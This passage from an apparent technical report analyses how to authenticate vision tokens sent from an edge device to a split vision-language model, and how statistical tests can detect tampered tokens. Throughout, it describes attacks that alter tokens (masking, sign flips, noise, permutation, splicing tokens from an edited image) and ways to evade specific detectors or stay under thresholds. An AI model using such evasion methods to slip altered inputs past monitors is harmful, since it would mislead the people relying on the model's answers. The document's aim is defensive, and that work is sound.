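If a relay decrypts traffic, the device and the model's server can add a MAC inside the TLS connection, using a key that the relay lacks. The relay can still read or block the tokens, but it can't change them unnoticed. For small devices that use CoAP, the IETF's OSCORE protocol also detects changes and encrypts the payload. The operator has to set up keys that the device and server share but the relay doesn't have, and any relay that legitimately edits messages will invalidate the tag.

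### A compromised device

An attacker who controls the edge device can alter the tokens before the device computes the tag, and the tag will still be valid. A digital signature, which uses a private key that only the device holds, has the same weakness. It does help with attribution, because the server cannot produce the device's signature and so cannot have made up the message.

Hardware attestation is a partial remedy. A protected chip on the device records a hash, or short fingerprint, of each piece of software before it runs. The server sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs both the number and its record. The server compares the record with a list of approved software and refuses the device if they don't match. The chip can also lock the MAC key so that only approved software can use it. The record should also cover the encoder's weights, because an attacker who replaced them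 could produce false tokens while running approved code.

This catches an attacker who installs a modified program, but not one who exploits a bug in an approved program after it has started, because the fingerprint covers only what the device loaded, not later changes in memory. If the encoder runs on an ordinary graphics processor and a protected chip only computes the tag, malware can also change the tokens as they pass between the two. Running the encoder inside a protected environment prevents this, but many small devices may lack one large enough.

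*VeriLLM* notes that protected hardware remains vulnerable to side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from signs such as timing, and makes everyone rely on a few manufacturers. The paper has some reason to stress these problems because it proposes a rival approach, but they are well known. An attacker who has the device can also measure its power use. NIST says that Ascon is easier to protect against such measurements than many traditional algorithms, though no algorithm is immune. Each device should have its own key, so that a thief who extracts one cannot use it to forge messages from other devices.

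Attestation doesn't protect against a false image either, because the chip will confirm that the software is approved even when the camera is pointed at a forged receipt.

### A relay that prunes or re-encodes tokens

Some designs reduce the number of tokens to save time or bandwidth. This is easy to combine with authentication if the device does the pruning, because the device can tag the tokens that remain. *Mercury*, by Liang and colleagues, prunes tokens on the device at the first transformer layer, keeping those most similar to the others in each small region of the image. The server fills the gaps with substitute tokens that it learned in advance and stores itself, so the substitutes never cross the network. On a Raspberry Pi with simulated mobile connections, *Mercury* was up to 2.27 times as fast as earlier methods.

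If a relay prunes even one token after the device has tagged the whole matrix, the tag no longer verifies, and the server cannot tell the pruning from an attack.

A hash tree would let the server verify the tokens that survive. The device hashes each token together with its position, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, remains. It authenticates the root along with the request number. To prove that a token belongs to the original matrix, the relay sends it with the neighbouring hashes that the server needs to recompute the root. With 1,225 tokens, each proof needs at most 11 hashes of 32 bytes, which add up to 352 bytes to a 4,096-byte token. Tokens sent together can share many of these hashes. The device should hash tokens and pairs under different labels so that an attacker cannot pass off one as the other. Ascon-CXOF128 accepts such labels.

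If only one server needs to check the tokens, a separate MAC for each is simpler. Each tag covers the request number, the position and the token, and all 1,225 tags come to 19,600 bytes, or 0.4% of the matrix. The tags are also faster to compute than hashes. According to the NIST draft, Ascon's hash function absorbs half as much data per step as its authenticated cipher and runs 12 rounds instead of eight, so hashing takes about three times as long, or 7.5 seconds on the microcontroller above.

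Hash trees are more useful when several parties need to check the data, because one signature on the root covers every token. *VeriLLM* uses them for chains of workers, where each worker signs the root for the hidden states it passes on, so any later alteration can be traced to a machine. The signature identifies the sender but doesn't prove that the worker computed the states correctly, so the system also needs audits.

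Both methods reveal which tokens an attacker has changed, but neither can verify that the relay dropped the right ones. A malicious relay could remove the tokens that show the total on the receipt and forward the rest with valid proofs. The device could limit this by authenticating a minimum number of tokens or a list of tokens that the relay must keep. To make the list, though, the device has to identify which tokens matter, which leaves little reason to have the relay do the pruning.

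Re-encoding is worse because it changes every token. If the relay converts each number from two bytes to one, every individual check fails. The device could avoid this by converting the numbers before it computes the tags. Otherwise, the relay has to verify the original tokens, convert them, and authenticate the result with its own key. The server can then identify which relay produced the message but must trust that relay not to have altered anything else.

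### Transmission without exact bits

Ordinary networks correct errors and resend lost data until the receiver has the same bits as the sender. Some proposed "semantic" communication systems skip this to save time or bandwidth. For instance, a device may turn the features directly into radio signals, so that interference slightly shifts every received number. The model can often tolerate small errors, but an exact MAC rejects a message if even one bit has changed. Even in a digital system with only one wrong bit in a million, a matrix of 40 million bits would contain about 40 errors, so an untampered message would almost never pass.

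With errors that rare, a separate MAC for each token may be enough. About 3% of the tokens would contain an error, and the server could discard them and keep the rest. An attacker would gain little by disguising tampering as transmission errors, since the server would discard the altered tokens too. Judging by the masking results, most of the tested models would lose little accuracy, though Qwen2.5-VL-7B might lose more.

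When every number is noisy, the server needs a noise-tolerant authentication code, which accepts small differences and rejects large ones. In a simple version, the device computes eight weighted sums of each token's 2,048 numbers. The weights are random, and only the device and the server can derive them, using their shared key and the request number. The device sends the sums over a reliable digital channel with an ordinary MAC. The server computes the same sums from the noisy tokens and checks how far they differ from the device's.

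If the token's squared length is 1 and the noise adds an average squared error of 0.01, then with suitably scaled weights, the squared difference in each sum averages 0.01 for a clean token and about 4 for a negated one, because negation moves a token by twice its length. A server that flags any token whose eight squared differences average more than 0.05 will miss a negated token about once in four million times and wrongly flag about 0.4% of clean requests. These figures are calculated for bell-shaped noise of a known strength, and a real radio channel would be less regular.

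The weights must remain secret. An attacker who knew them could change a token drastically while leaving all eight sums the same, since eight sums place few constraints on 2,048 numbers.

The manipulation budget matters again if the device sums over the whole matrix instead of each token. Noise then adds about 12 in total, or 0.01 for each of 1,225 tokens, and each negated token adds 4. If the server has to accept twice the usual noise because conditions vary, an attacker could negate about three tokens and stay within the tolerance. Separate sums for each token avoid this, but they require sending another 19,600 bytes over a digital channel, at two bytes per sum.

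Even then, an attacker can make changes no larger than the noise the server accepts. A threshold of 0.05 lets an attacker move every token by about a fifth of its length. Zhang and colleagues did not test changes that small, so their results don't show how much harm they could do. Rossolini and colleagues found that small coordinated changes to pixels can badly mislead image classifiers, so small changes to tokens may be harmful too.

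## Statistical tests on the received tokens

A compromised edge device can send false tokens with a valid tag, so the server may also need a reference-free test. The operator first runs the encoder on a few thousand ordinary photographs and stores statistics of the resulting tokens. The server then scores each token of a new request against these statistics.

Nobody appears to have published a trial of these simple tests on the four alterations that Zhang and colleagues used. The results for individual tests below are therefore calculated from the score formulas. They use the receipt example, in which each token has 2,048 numbers and 122 of the 1,225 tokens are altered.

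### Length

The length, or norm, of a token is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. If clean tokens have an average length m and a standard deviation s, the server can score a received token v̂ as

z = (‖v̂‖ − m) / s

and flag it when z is far from zero in either direction.

A masked token is a vector of 2,048 zeros. An encoder almost never produces such a vector, so the server could flag any request that contains even one, with almost no false alarms. An attacker could evade this check by replacing tokens with the average clean token, scaled to a normal length, which would remove much the same information from the image.

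The length test misses sign flips and permutation, since neither changes a token's length.

Gaussian noise at the published strength makes a token of d numbers about √(1 + d) times as long. That is about 45 times in the receipt example and 91 times for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, whose tokens have 8,192 numbers. A length test would easily detect this. But if the code that Zhang and colleagues ran divides the noise by √d, the noise is about as long as the token and lengthens it by only 41%, which natural variation could hide. An attacker can also evade the test by shrinking each noisy token back to its original length, which takes one multiplication per number.

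### Direction

The server can also check which way a token points. If μ is the average of the clean tokens, the cosine

c = (v̂ · μ) / (‖v̂‖ ‖μ‖)

runs from 1 (the same direction as μ) to −1 (the opposite direction), and negating a token turns c into −c.

This test only helps if clean tokens share a direction. If every clean token has the same length ℓ, their average cosine with the mean token μ is ‖μ‖/ℓ, so an operator can estimate how well the test might work by comparing the mean token's length with that of a typical token. Suppose clean cosines follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.1. With the threshold set to wrongly flag about 1% of clean requests, the server would catch 99.99% of negated tokens. If the mean were 0.05 with the same spread, it would catch about one negated token in 2,000. There seems to be no published measurement of this mean for the Qwen2.5-VL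 or InternVL3.5 models.

Gaussian noise at the published strength pushes the cosine close to zero, whatever it was before. Masking makes the cosine undefined, because the formula divides by a length of zero. In most programming languages the result is "not a number", and comparing that value with a threshold returns false. A program that flags tokens whose cosine is below the threshold would therefore miss masked tokens, so it needs a separate check for zeros.

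### Mahalanobis distance

Some of the 2,048 numbers vary a lot from one clean token to the next, and others hardly vary. Many also rise and fall together. The Mahalanobis distance takes this into account:

D² = (v̂ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v̂ − μ),

where the covariance matrix Σ records how much each number varies and how each pair varies together. The effect is to measure distance in standard deviations. If clean tokens follow a multidimensional bell curve, D² averages 2,048 and has a standard deviation of 64.

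This test is much harder to fool with noise than a length test. Noise at the published strength raises D² for a typical token to at least about four million. Even weaker noise, only as long as the token, adds at least about 2,048 to D². Random noise spreads equally over all directions, including those in which clean tokens hardly vary, where a small change adds a lot to D².

Sign flips can be harder to detect. Negating a token raises D² by 4κ² on average, where κ is the Mahalanobis distance between μ and the zero vector. If κ is 3, the increase is 36, which is small next to the normal spread of 64. At a false alarm rate of 1% per request, the server would then catch only about one negated token in 10,000.

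It can do far better with the same stored statistics by looking only along the direction that separates clean tokens from negated ones:

t = μᵀ Σ⁻¹ v̂ / κ.

For clean tokens, t averages κ with a standard deviation of 1, and for negated tokens it averages −κ. With κ = 3 and the same false alarm rate, this score detects about 95% of negated tokens. The full distance does worse because it adds up variation from 2,048 directions, nearly all of which contain no evidence of the flip. The calculation assumes an idealised bell curve, so real rates would differ.

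Masking can make a token look too normal. The masked token's D² is κ², which is 9 in this example, compared with about 2,048 for a clean token. The server should therefore flag unusually small distances as well as unusually large ones.

The matrix Σ has about 2.1 million distinct entries, so the operator needs far more than 2,048 clean tokens to estimate it well. Scoring one photograph takes about five billion multiplications, roughly a thousandth of what a language model with three billion parameters needs to process the same tokens.

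### Neighbours and positions

All the scores so far judge a token without regard to its place in the image, so they can't detect permutation, which keeps every token and changes only the order. A test for permutation has to use position. One option is to compare each token with its neighbours in the grid, up to eight of them, and average the cosines:

aᵢ = average of cos(v̂ᵢ, v̂ⱼ) over the neighbours j of position i.

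Adjacent squares of a photograph often show the same surface or object, so aᵢ should usually be high. A token moved to a random place will tend to match its new neighbours less well. The test is weaker at edges and lettering, where neighbouring tokens differ even without tampering. On a receipt, it would probably miss a swap of two blank tokens, although such a swap should do little harm.

The neighbour test can detect sign flips even when clean tokens have no common direction, because a negated token points away from its neighbours. If a random tenth of the tokens are negated, about one in ten of a negated token's neighbours is also negated, so its average agreement with them falls from a to about −0.8a.

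An attacker can avoid most of the unusual scores in a neighbour comparison by negating a solid block of tokens. Two negated neighbours still agree with each other, since the minus signs cancel. A budget of 122 tokens covers an 11 × 11 block, in which 81 tokens have only negated neighbours and so keep their normal scores. Only the 40 tokens on the rim and the clean tokens just outside it have unusual scores. The attacker might choose a block anyway to target the total on a receipt, which occupies one compact area.

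The server could also predict each token's original position in the photograph, as Leggio and colleagues did, and compare it with the position where the token arrived. In their tests, a simple linear predictor was nearly perfect on tokens from the early layers but much worse on later ones, while a small transformer stayed accurate throughout. The server would need a predictor trained for Qwen2.5-VL, whose token grid changes with the size of the photograph.

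### What each test would register

The table gives the calculated, not measured, effect on an altered token when the attacker picks a tenth of the tokens at random. Here ℓ, c and a are the token's clean length, cosine and neighbour agreement, and the noise follows the published formula.

| Alteration | Length | Cosine to average token | Mahalanobis D² | Agreement with neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
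| None | ℓ | c | about 2,048 | a |
| Masking | 0 | undefined | κ² (too low if κ is well below 45) | undefined |
| Sign flip | ℓ | −c | up by about 4κ² | about −0.8a |
| Gaussian noise | about 45ℓ | near 0 | about 4 million or more | near 0 |
| Permutation | ℓ | c | unchanged | usually lower |

Permutation is the hardest to detect, but at this budget it does the least damage. A server that checked for zeros, extreme lengths and reversed directions would have a reasonable chance of detecting the other three, if clean tokens are regular enough for the differences to show.

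These alterations are crude, however. An attacker who controls the phone could edit the photograph to show a different total, run the encoder on the edited version, and copy only the tokens that cover the total into the original matrix. Those tokens would probably pass every test in the table because they come from the real encoder and belong in those positions, and the model could give a fluent wrong answer. A learned detector, such as an autoencoder, might detect subtler mismatches between the copied tokens and the rest of the image.

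### Clean tokens that look altered

Extreme values are more common in real tokens than a bell curve predicts. *MiX* (2026), a paper on running vision-language models with low-precision numbers, reports values from Qwen2-VL-7B as it read text from an image of an invoice. The individual numbers in the vision tokens averaged 0.312 in magnitude, about 34 times the average for text tokens. The top 1% exceeded 2.07, which is 6.6 times the vision-token average. In a bell curve centred on zero, that ratio would be about 3.2. An operator who set thresholds from a bell curve would therefore get more false alarms than planned. Setting them from the scores of clean requests is safer.

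Vision transformers also tend to produce a few whole tokens with much larger norms than the rest. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces them to a small set of neurons that write large values into particular tokens. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) counts the 2% of each model's tokens with the largest norms as outliers. For a photograph with 1,225 tokens, that cutoff would pick out about 24 on average, so an alarm triggered by any token above it would flag nearly every clean request.

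Some vision tokens may still be unusually long in the language model. *LatentLens* examined the longest vision token in each of its models and found that all of the token's numbers, not just a few, were larger than usual. A cosine doesn't depend on overall size, so a direction test may work better on these tokens than a length test. In the models built on LLaMA3-8B, the longest token appeared at the language model's input, where the device in the receipt example hands over to the server. In those built on OLMo and Qwen2, it appeared at layer 24.

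Other extreme values arise inside the language model. *Mind the Spike* (2026) studies spikes on image tokens in Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, and links them to particular blocks of the language model. It also passed the same intermediate states to the text-only models these systems were built from. In seven pairs of models, the text-only model produced a spike on the same token for 66% to 100% of the images that had a spike. These spikes matter most in chains of workers, where a length limit that suits one hop could cause constant false alarms at the next.

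It may be possible to remove the natural outliers from the tokens the edge device sends. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* describes adding an extra token outside the image and activating the neurons responsible for the outliers at that token, which shifts the large values onto it. Models modified this way performed about as well as models retrained with such extra tokens, called registers. If the edge device did this and sent only the other tokens, they should vary less in length, and the server could set tighter limits. Nobody seems to have tried this as a security measure.

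Some legitimate processing also makes clean tokens look odd. Pruning leaves gaps in the grid, so the server must know each token's original position to find its neighbours. Merging replaces several tokens with their average, which is usually a shorter vector. If two tokens of equal length have a cosine similarity of 0.5, their average is 13% shorter than either.

A permutation test is harder to use when the device deliberately shuffles tokens to hide the image's layout from the server. Every clean request then looks permuted, and a server that worked out the original order would undo the privacy protection. Leggio and colleagues propose a better privacy defence, which removes position information from the device's half of the model and retrains that half to compensate. This defence would probably also remove the evidence that a permutation test relies on.

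Privacy noise could make some tampering easier to detect. *CAPRECOVER* (Xiu and Zhang, 2025) adds random noise to the features after each layer and subtracts it in the next, so that an eavesdropper sees only noisy values. In a split model, the server would have to know the noise r to subtract it, and it should run most of its tests after the subtraction. If an attacker on the link who didn't know r flipped the sign of a noisy token v + r, the server's subtraction would leave −v − 2r. When the noise is half as long as the original token v and unrelated to it, this result is about 41% longer than v, so a length test gains some chance of catching the flip. The server must check for zeros before the subtraction, because subtracting the noise turns a masked token into −r.

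### Running averages in *SENTINEL*

The most thoroughly tested system of this kind is *SENTINEL*, which looks for dishonest workers during language-model training. It depends on trusted machines, called verifiers, that inspect everything passed between the model's stages. The verifiers don't repeat the workers' calculations, and they run fast enough on ordinary processors.

Training starts with a warm-up period of 1,000 steps in which all workers are honest. Each verifier keeps a running average m of the activations at its stage. At every step, the new average is 90% of the old one plus 10% of the mean of the workers' latest activations. The verifier then compares each worker's activations h with the average from the step before, using four distances:

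- The mean absolute difference is the average of |h − m| over all the numbers.
- The normalised Euclidean distance is the average squared difference after rescaling both h and m to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
- The sign-flip ratio is the share of numbers in h whose sign differs from that of the matching number in m.
- The sliced Wasserstein distance projects h and m onto random directions and measures how far apart the two sets of projected values are.

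Each distance has its own threshold, based on the quartiles of recent honest results. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, the verifier flags a worker whose distance Γ satisfies

|Γ − q₂| ≥ k(q₃ − q₁)

for any of the four. The usual value of k is 1.5, which would flag 4.3% of honest results on each distance if they followed a bell curve. *SENTINEL* therefore adjusts k to keep false alarms below a chosen rate, such as 1%. Flagged activations don't enter the running average. A worker that exceeds a threshold a hundredfold loses its place at once, while milder offenders have five chances and can earn them back with 100 clean steps.

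The main experiments used a model with 0.6 billion parameters and measured the F1 score, which combines the share of banned workers that were malicious with the share of malicious workers that were banned. The table shows some of the results. Without an attack, the final loss (a measure of the model's errors) was about 3.82.

| What malicious workers did | F1 (%) | Average steps before a ban | Final loss without checks | Final loss with *SENTINEL* |
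|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent zeros as activations | 100.0 | 6.5 | 11.761 | 3.809 |
| Negated their activations | 100.0 | 6.4 | 4.109 | 3.824 |
| Sent random values as activations | 100.0 | 6.5 | 7.778 | 3.827 |
| Sent activations 100 steps old | 94.1 | 13.2 | 7.675 | 3.841 |
| Added noise to their activations | 88.0 | 14.6 | 3.892 | 3.830 |
| Negated their gradients | 0.0 | no bans | 3.893 | 3.893 |

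The first two rows resemble masking and sign flips with a budget of 100%, and *SENTINEL* caught every worker in both. It caught none of the workers who negated gradients, probably because gradients average out close to zero, so their signs agree with the running average only about half the time both before and after negation. The cosine test has the same weakness when clean tokens lack a common direction.

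No single distance was enough to detect a mixture of attacks. The sign-flip ratio alone gave an F1 of 56.6% and the mean absolute difference alone gave 79.0%, while all four distances together gave 87.8%. The verifiers also needed the running average. When they compared workers only with the current step's average, fewer than a quarter of the workers they banned were malicious. *SENTINEL* also caught all the attackers who kept their own running averages and drifted slowly away from them, presumably because most workers were honest and still determined most of the true average.

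The F1 scores claimed in the paper's introduction (consistently above 90%) and conclusion (above 85%) both somewhat overstate the results. Mixed attacks on the 0.6-billion-parameter model gave scores between 86.7% and 89.5% on three datasets. The score was 79.6% for a model with about four billion parameters, where nearly a third of the malicious workers were not banned.

*SENTINEL*'s results also show that weak attacks may go undetected. Across more than 75 attack setups, the verifiers caught attacks that hardly changed the loss less often than those that raised it most. With a 1.2-billion-parameter model, they never caught the workers who added noise, but the final loss was about the same as in runs where they caught every attacker. The paper supports this with a mathematical argument that, under some simplifying assumptions, undetected changes can shift the final model only by an amount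 proportional to the detection threshold.

That is reassuring for training, which spreads the effect of any one bad step over thousands of others, but it offers little reassurance for inference, where one altered request can produce a wrong answer that nothing later corrects. Detection is also too slow for inference. A ban after six or seven steps is quick in a training run of 5,000 steps, but a server that needed six altered requests to identify a compromised phone would already have answered several of them.

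Each of the four distances also reduces a worker's whole output to a single number. Suppose the signs in a clean request differ from the average in 30% of places. Negating every token raises the ratio to 70%, but negating a tenth of them raises it only to 34%. For small budgets, the server would do better to score tokens separately and combine the scores.

### *SENTINEL* on inference

Shi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spots of Detection*, later tested *SENTINEL* on inference, using three language models split across five workers. It accepted 97.78% of clean runs for Muse-Glimmer-30B but raised false alarms on most clean runs for the other two models, accepting only 28.89% for Gemma-4-31B-IT and 12.22% for Qwen3.8-27B.

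The test was also poor at telling attacked runs from clean ones. It accepted 97.78% of attacked Muse runs, the same share as for clean runs, and slightly more attacked Gemma runs than clean ones. The attack made changes no larger than the rounding differences between honest machines, so a statistical test was unlikely to detect it. The false alarms are more relevant to vision tokens than these misses, because negating a token is a far larger change and the false alarms occurred without any tampering.

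Shi and colleagues don't explain the false alarms. One plausible cause is that *SENTINEL* was designed for training, where successive batches of text resemble each other much more than individual requests do. The trial mixed mathematics problems, programming tasks and writing instructions, and a running average over such a mixture may not describe any of them well. Photographs probably raise the same difficulty, since a server that has mostly received street scenes could flag untampered tokens from a photograph of a receipt. Separate baselines for documents, outdoor scenes and other common types of image might help, but the server would have to choose the baseline using the same tokens that an attacker may have altered.

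## How few altered tokens a statistical test can notice

The server accepts or refuses a whole request, so in the receipt example it has to combine 1,225 token scores into one decision. The best way to combine them depends on the manipulation budget. An average can detect a faint change to 122 tokens but will miss one badly altered token, while a test of the most extreme score does the reverse.

To compare the rules, suppose for now that token scores are independent, that clean tokens' scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that altering a token raises its score by μ. In the earlier cosine examples, negating a token gives a μ of 8 if clean cosines average 0.4, but only 1 if they average 0.05. The detection rates below are calculated from these assumptions, and nobody appears to have measured them on altered vision tokens.

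### Average, count and maximum

The average of 1,225 clean scores has a standard deviation of 1/35, because 35 is the square root of 1,225. Altering k tokens raises the average by kμ/1,225, or kμ/35 standard deviations. When μ is 1, altering 122 tokens raises the average by 3.5 standard deviations, and altering 12 raises it by a third of one.

A maximum test flags the request if any token's score passes a threshold. Keeping false alarms to 1% of requests, as before, means wrongly flagging only about one clean token in 122,000, which requires a threshold of 4.31 standard deviations.

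A count test uses a lower threshold and counts the tokens that exceed it. Suppose the threshold wrongly flags 1% of clean tokens and catches 30% of altered ones. A clean request then produces about 12 flags, with a standard deviation of 3.5. Altering 122 tokens adds about 35 flags, or 10 standard deviations. Altering 12 adds 3.5 flags, or one standard deviation, and altering one adds 0.3 of a flag. Both are well within normal variation. If the server refuses requests with 22 or more flags, it will refuse 0.7% of clean requests, about 7% of those with 12 altered tokens and almost all of those with 122.

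The next table compares the rules against three attacks, with false alarms on at most 1% of requests. The two count tests differ in how many clean tokens they wrongly flag.

| Altered tokens | Shift of each | Average | Count (1% of clean tokens) | Count (0.1% of clean tokens) | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 122 | 1 | 88% | 56% | 24% | 6% |
| 12 | 3 | 10% | 45% | 87% | 70% |
| 1 | 5 | 1% | 1% | 4% | 76% |

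The first row is the weaker cosine example. A server that judged tokens one at a time would catch only one negated token in about 2,000, but averaging the same scores catches most requests that contain 122 negated tokens. With 12 altered tokens, a stricter threshold nearly doubles the count test's detection rate. The operator can't know in advance which row an attack will match.

### The limit for any test

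The mathematician Yuri Ingster worked out how large a shift has to be before any test can detect it. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, state his result for n independent scores. They write the altered share as n^−β and the shift as √(2r ln n), so β measures how rare the altered tokens are and r how far they move. Detection requires r to exceed

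- β − 1/2, for β between 1/2 and 3/4
- (1 − √(1 − β))², for β above 3/4.

As n grows, the best possible test becomes almost perfect above this boundary and no better than guessing below it.

For 12 altered tokens out of 1,225, β is 0.65, so r must exceed 0.15 and the shift must exceed about 1.5 standard deviations. For one token, β is 1 and the shift must exceed about 3.8 standard deviations. For 122 tokens, β is 0.32, which is below Ingster's range. For these denser changes, *Large-Scale inference with block structure* (Kou and Walther, 2019) gives a boundary of n^(β − 1/2), or about 0.29 standard deviations here.

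The boundary is too optimistic for a single photograph because it describes what happens as n grows without limit. This table compares it with the calculated shift at which the best rule in the previous table catches 90% of altered requests with a false alarm rate of at most 1%.

| Altered tokens | Shift at the boundary | Shift for 90% detection | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 122 | 0.29 | 1.0 | Average |
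| 12 | 1.5 | 3.1 | Count (0.1%) |
| 1 | 3.8 | 5.6 | Maximum |

If clean cosines have a standard deviation of 0.1, their mean must be about 0.28 for the server to detect a single negated token this reliably. The required mean drops to about 0.16 for 12 negated tokens and 0.05 for 122.

Donoho and Jin warn that detection near the boundary can require enormous samples. In one of their examples, with β = 1/2 and r = 0.05, the shift is above the boundary, but its signal is below the typical noise level even with ten billion observations.

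### Higher criticism

Higher criticism is a way to run the count test without choosing its threshold in advance. The idea comes from a story that the statistician John Tukey told in his 1976 class notes. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey proposed measuring the gap between the two counts in standard deviations, which gives −0.43 in this case. Donoho and Jin measure it at every level and keep the largest value:

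1. Give each token a p-value, the probability that a clean token would score at least as high.
2. Sort the p-values from the smallest, p₍₁₎, to the largest.
3. For each i up to n/2, calculate √n (i/n − p₍ᵢ₎) / √(p₍ᵢ₎(1 − p₍ᵢ₎)).
4. Flag the request if the largest result passes a critical value.

They proved that, for large n, this method detects any shift above Ingster's boundary without being told the shift or the number of altered tokens. Their proof also shows that when r is below 1/4, the most informative threshold is twice the shift. Few altered tokens score that high, but as the threshold rises, clean tokens above it become rare even faster. For 12 altered tokens with a shift of 1.5, the server should therefore look for scores above about 3.

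In practice, the smallest p-value can dominate the result. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2014) reports a simulated critical value of 10.08 for the basic version of higher criticism, with 1,000 independent scores and a 1% false alarm rate. In a request of 1,225 tokens, one p-value below about 8 in a million is enough to exceed that value, so at this false alarm rate the basic version is nearly the same as the maximum test.

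A variant called HC⁺ excludes p-values below 1/n and has a critical value of only 3.95. With 12 altered tokens and a shift of 3, about 6.8 tokens would have p-values below 0.001, compared with 1.2 in a clean request. This excess is five standard deviations, and HC⁺ would catch at least about 73% of such requests. With 122 altered tokens and a shift of 1, the expected excess peaks at about 3.4 standard deviations, which is below the critical value, so HC⁺ would miss many requests that a test based on the average would catch.

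HC⁺ rarely detects a single altered token, however extreme, because it leaves out the p-values that would reveal it. *Asymptotics of higher criticism via Gaussian approximation* (2025) confirms theoretically that excluding the smallest significance levels greatly reduces power when altered scores are very rare. The operator could run HC⁺ and a maximum test together, each with a false alarm rate of 0.5%, and flag a request if either passes its threshold. Adding the average as a third test would cover faint changes to many tokens, but all three tests would then need stricter thresholds.

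*Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2010) gives a rough guide to which test suits which number of altered tokens. If n^(1−β) of a request's n tokens are altered, summing the squares of all the scores is close to optimal for β up to 1/2, higher criticism works throughout the range above 1/2, and the maximum test is optimal from 3/4 upwards. In a request of 1,225 tokens, β is 1/2 when 35 tokens are altered and 3/4 when about six are.

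### Altered tokens that lie together

An attacker who wants to change the total on a receipt will probably alter adjacent tokens. This helps the server if its token scores don't depend on neighbours, because it can average the scores over small groups of adjacent tokens and look for the most unusual group. For 12 altered tokens in a row, the detection boundary falls from about 1.5 standard deviations to 0.9 under Kou and Walther's formula.

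Testing every possible group would create many more chances of a false alarm. Kou and Walther avoid this by testing only about n log n intervals, which approximate all the others, and applying higher criticism separately to intervals of each length. If a server tested 12,000 groups in this example, it would need a threshold of about 4.8 standard deviations for each group average. It would then catch 90% of requests with 12 adjacent altered tokens at a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations per token, compared with 3.1 for scattered tokens. These figures hold only if token scores are independent, which is least likely for neighbouring tokens.

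### Correlated tokens

Tokens from one image are correlated, so if one token from a blank stretch of paper looks unusual, its neighbours probably will too. Hall and Jin (2008), in *Properties of higher criticism under strong dependence*, found that short-range correlation has little effect on higher criticism when n is large. Under strong correlation, the data behave like large blocks that each contain only one independent score.

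Suppose the 1,225 tokens formed 136 blocks of nine with identical clean scores. The count test would still produce about 12 false flags on average, but they would come in groups of nine, so their standard deviation would rise from 3.5 to 10.4. The 35 extra flags from 122 altered tokens would amount to 3.4 standard deviations instead of 10. The correlation would affect the maximum test less. With only 136 independent scores, its false alarms would become rarer, and the operator could lower its threshold. Hall and Jin likewise found the maximum less sensitive than higher criticism with independent data but more robust to correlation.

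Differences between whole photographs are worse for the average. If the average score of a clean request varied by 0.1 from one photograph to another, because some are documents and others are street scenes, shifting the scores of 122 tokens by 1 would move the average by about one standard deviation instead of 3.5. Subtracting the request's median score from every token would remove much of this variation but also nearly 90% of the signal, because a shift of 1 in a tenth of the tokens raises the median almost as much as the average. The subtraction works better against large shifts, and would remove less than a fifth of the signal at a shift of 8, as in the stronger cosine example.

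Correlation between scores can also help detection. Hall and Jin show that differences between successive scores can reveal very small shifts when the clean scores change smoothly, but the method needs information about how far the correlation extends. *Innovated higher criticism for detecting sparse signals in correlated noise* (2009) also uses known correlations to improve detection. Comparing image tokens with their neighbours relies on the same kind of correlation.

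### Calibrating on whole requests

The operator can correct the false alarm rate without modelling the correlations. The server runs the complete test on a large set of clean requests, records one final score for each, and sets the threshold so that only 1% of the scores exceed it. These scores already reflect the correlations within each request, so the threshold accounts for them. With 1,000 clean requests, the true false alarm rate would typically lie between 0.7% and 1.3%, and with 10,000, between 0.9% and 1.1%. Calibration works only if new requests resemble the ones used to set the threshold, and it can't recover the detection rate lost to correlation.

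Thresholds from theory can be badly wrong on real data. Donoho and Jin applied higher criticism to gene measurements from leukaemia patients and got a score of 6.1. Simulated bell-curve data produced a score that high about once in 20,000 tries, but shuffled versions of the real measurements did so about once in 100.

The p-values for single tokens need calibration too. To calculate one, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, count the stored clean examples that look at least as unusual as the new one, add one, and divide by the number of stored examples plus one. A p-value of 8 in a million therefore requires at least 122,000 stored tokens, or 100 photographs. Tokens within a photograph are correlated, so the operator should collect many more.

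The new p-values are also correlated because they all depend on the same stored examples. Bates and colleagues show that this can invalidate Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of the p-values. With three times as many new examples as stored ones, the method's false alarm rate is 20.5% instead of the intended 5%. Their formula gives a false alarm rate of almost exactly 5% for 2,000 stored photographs and one new one, so the correlations within each image are the more serious problem.

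### Evidence from related settings

Several studies have compared such rules on real models, but not on altered vision tokens. The closest is *DiFR* (2025), which checks whether a provider ran a language model correctly by comparing its output with a trusted recomputation. *DiFR* averages the token scores by default, but to find a rare sampling bug in Qwen3-30B-A3B, it set all but the highest 0.01% of scores to zero before averaging. This separated faulty from correct runs at a 1% false alarm rate with 10,000 tokens, about as many as in eight photographs like the receipt. *DiFR* recommends monitoring several rules at once, since they can be calculated from the same token scores with little computation.

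*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) detects false statements in language models' answers. Taking the maximum of each learned feature beat averaging in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, though the average gains were modest, at 1.5 to 2.1 AUROC points on a scale of 100. *DiFA* (2026), a detector of unusual text, computes four summaries of the token scores, including the maximum and the average of the highest few, and learns how much weight to give each. A server could do the same with vision tokens, but it would need examples of tampering to learn from and might do poorly on attacks unlike them.

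*Pattern Detection in the Activation Space for Identifying Synthesized Content* (2021) compared higher criticism with the Berk-Jones statistic, a closely related test, on a network's internal activations. Berk-Jones was better at detecting individual computer-generated images. The two tests have the same theoretical detection boundary, so an operator might reasonably try both.

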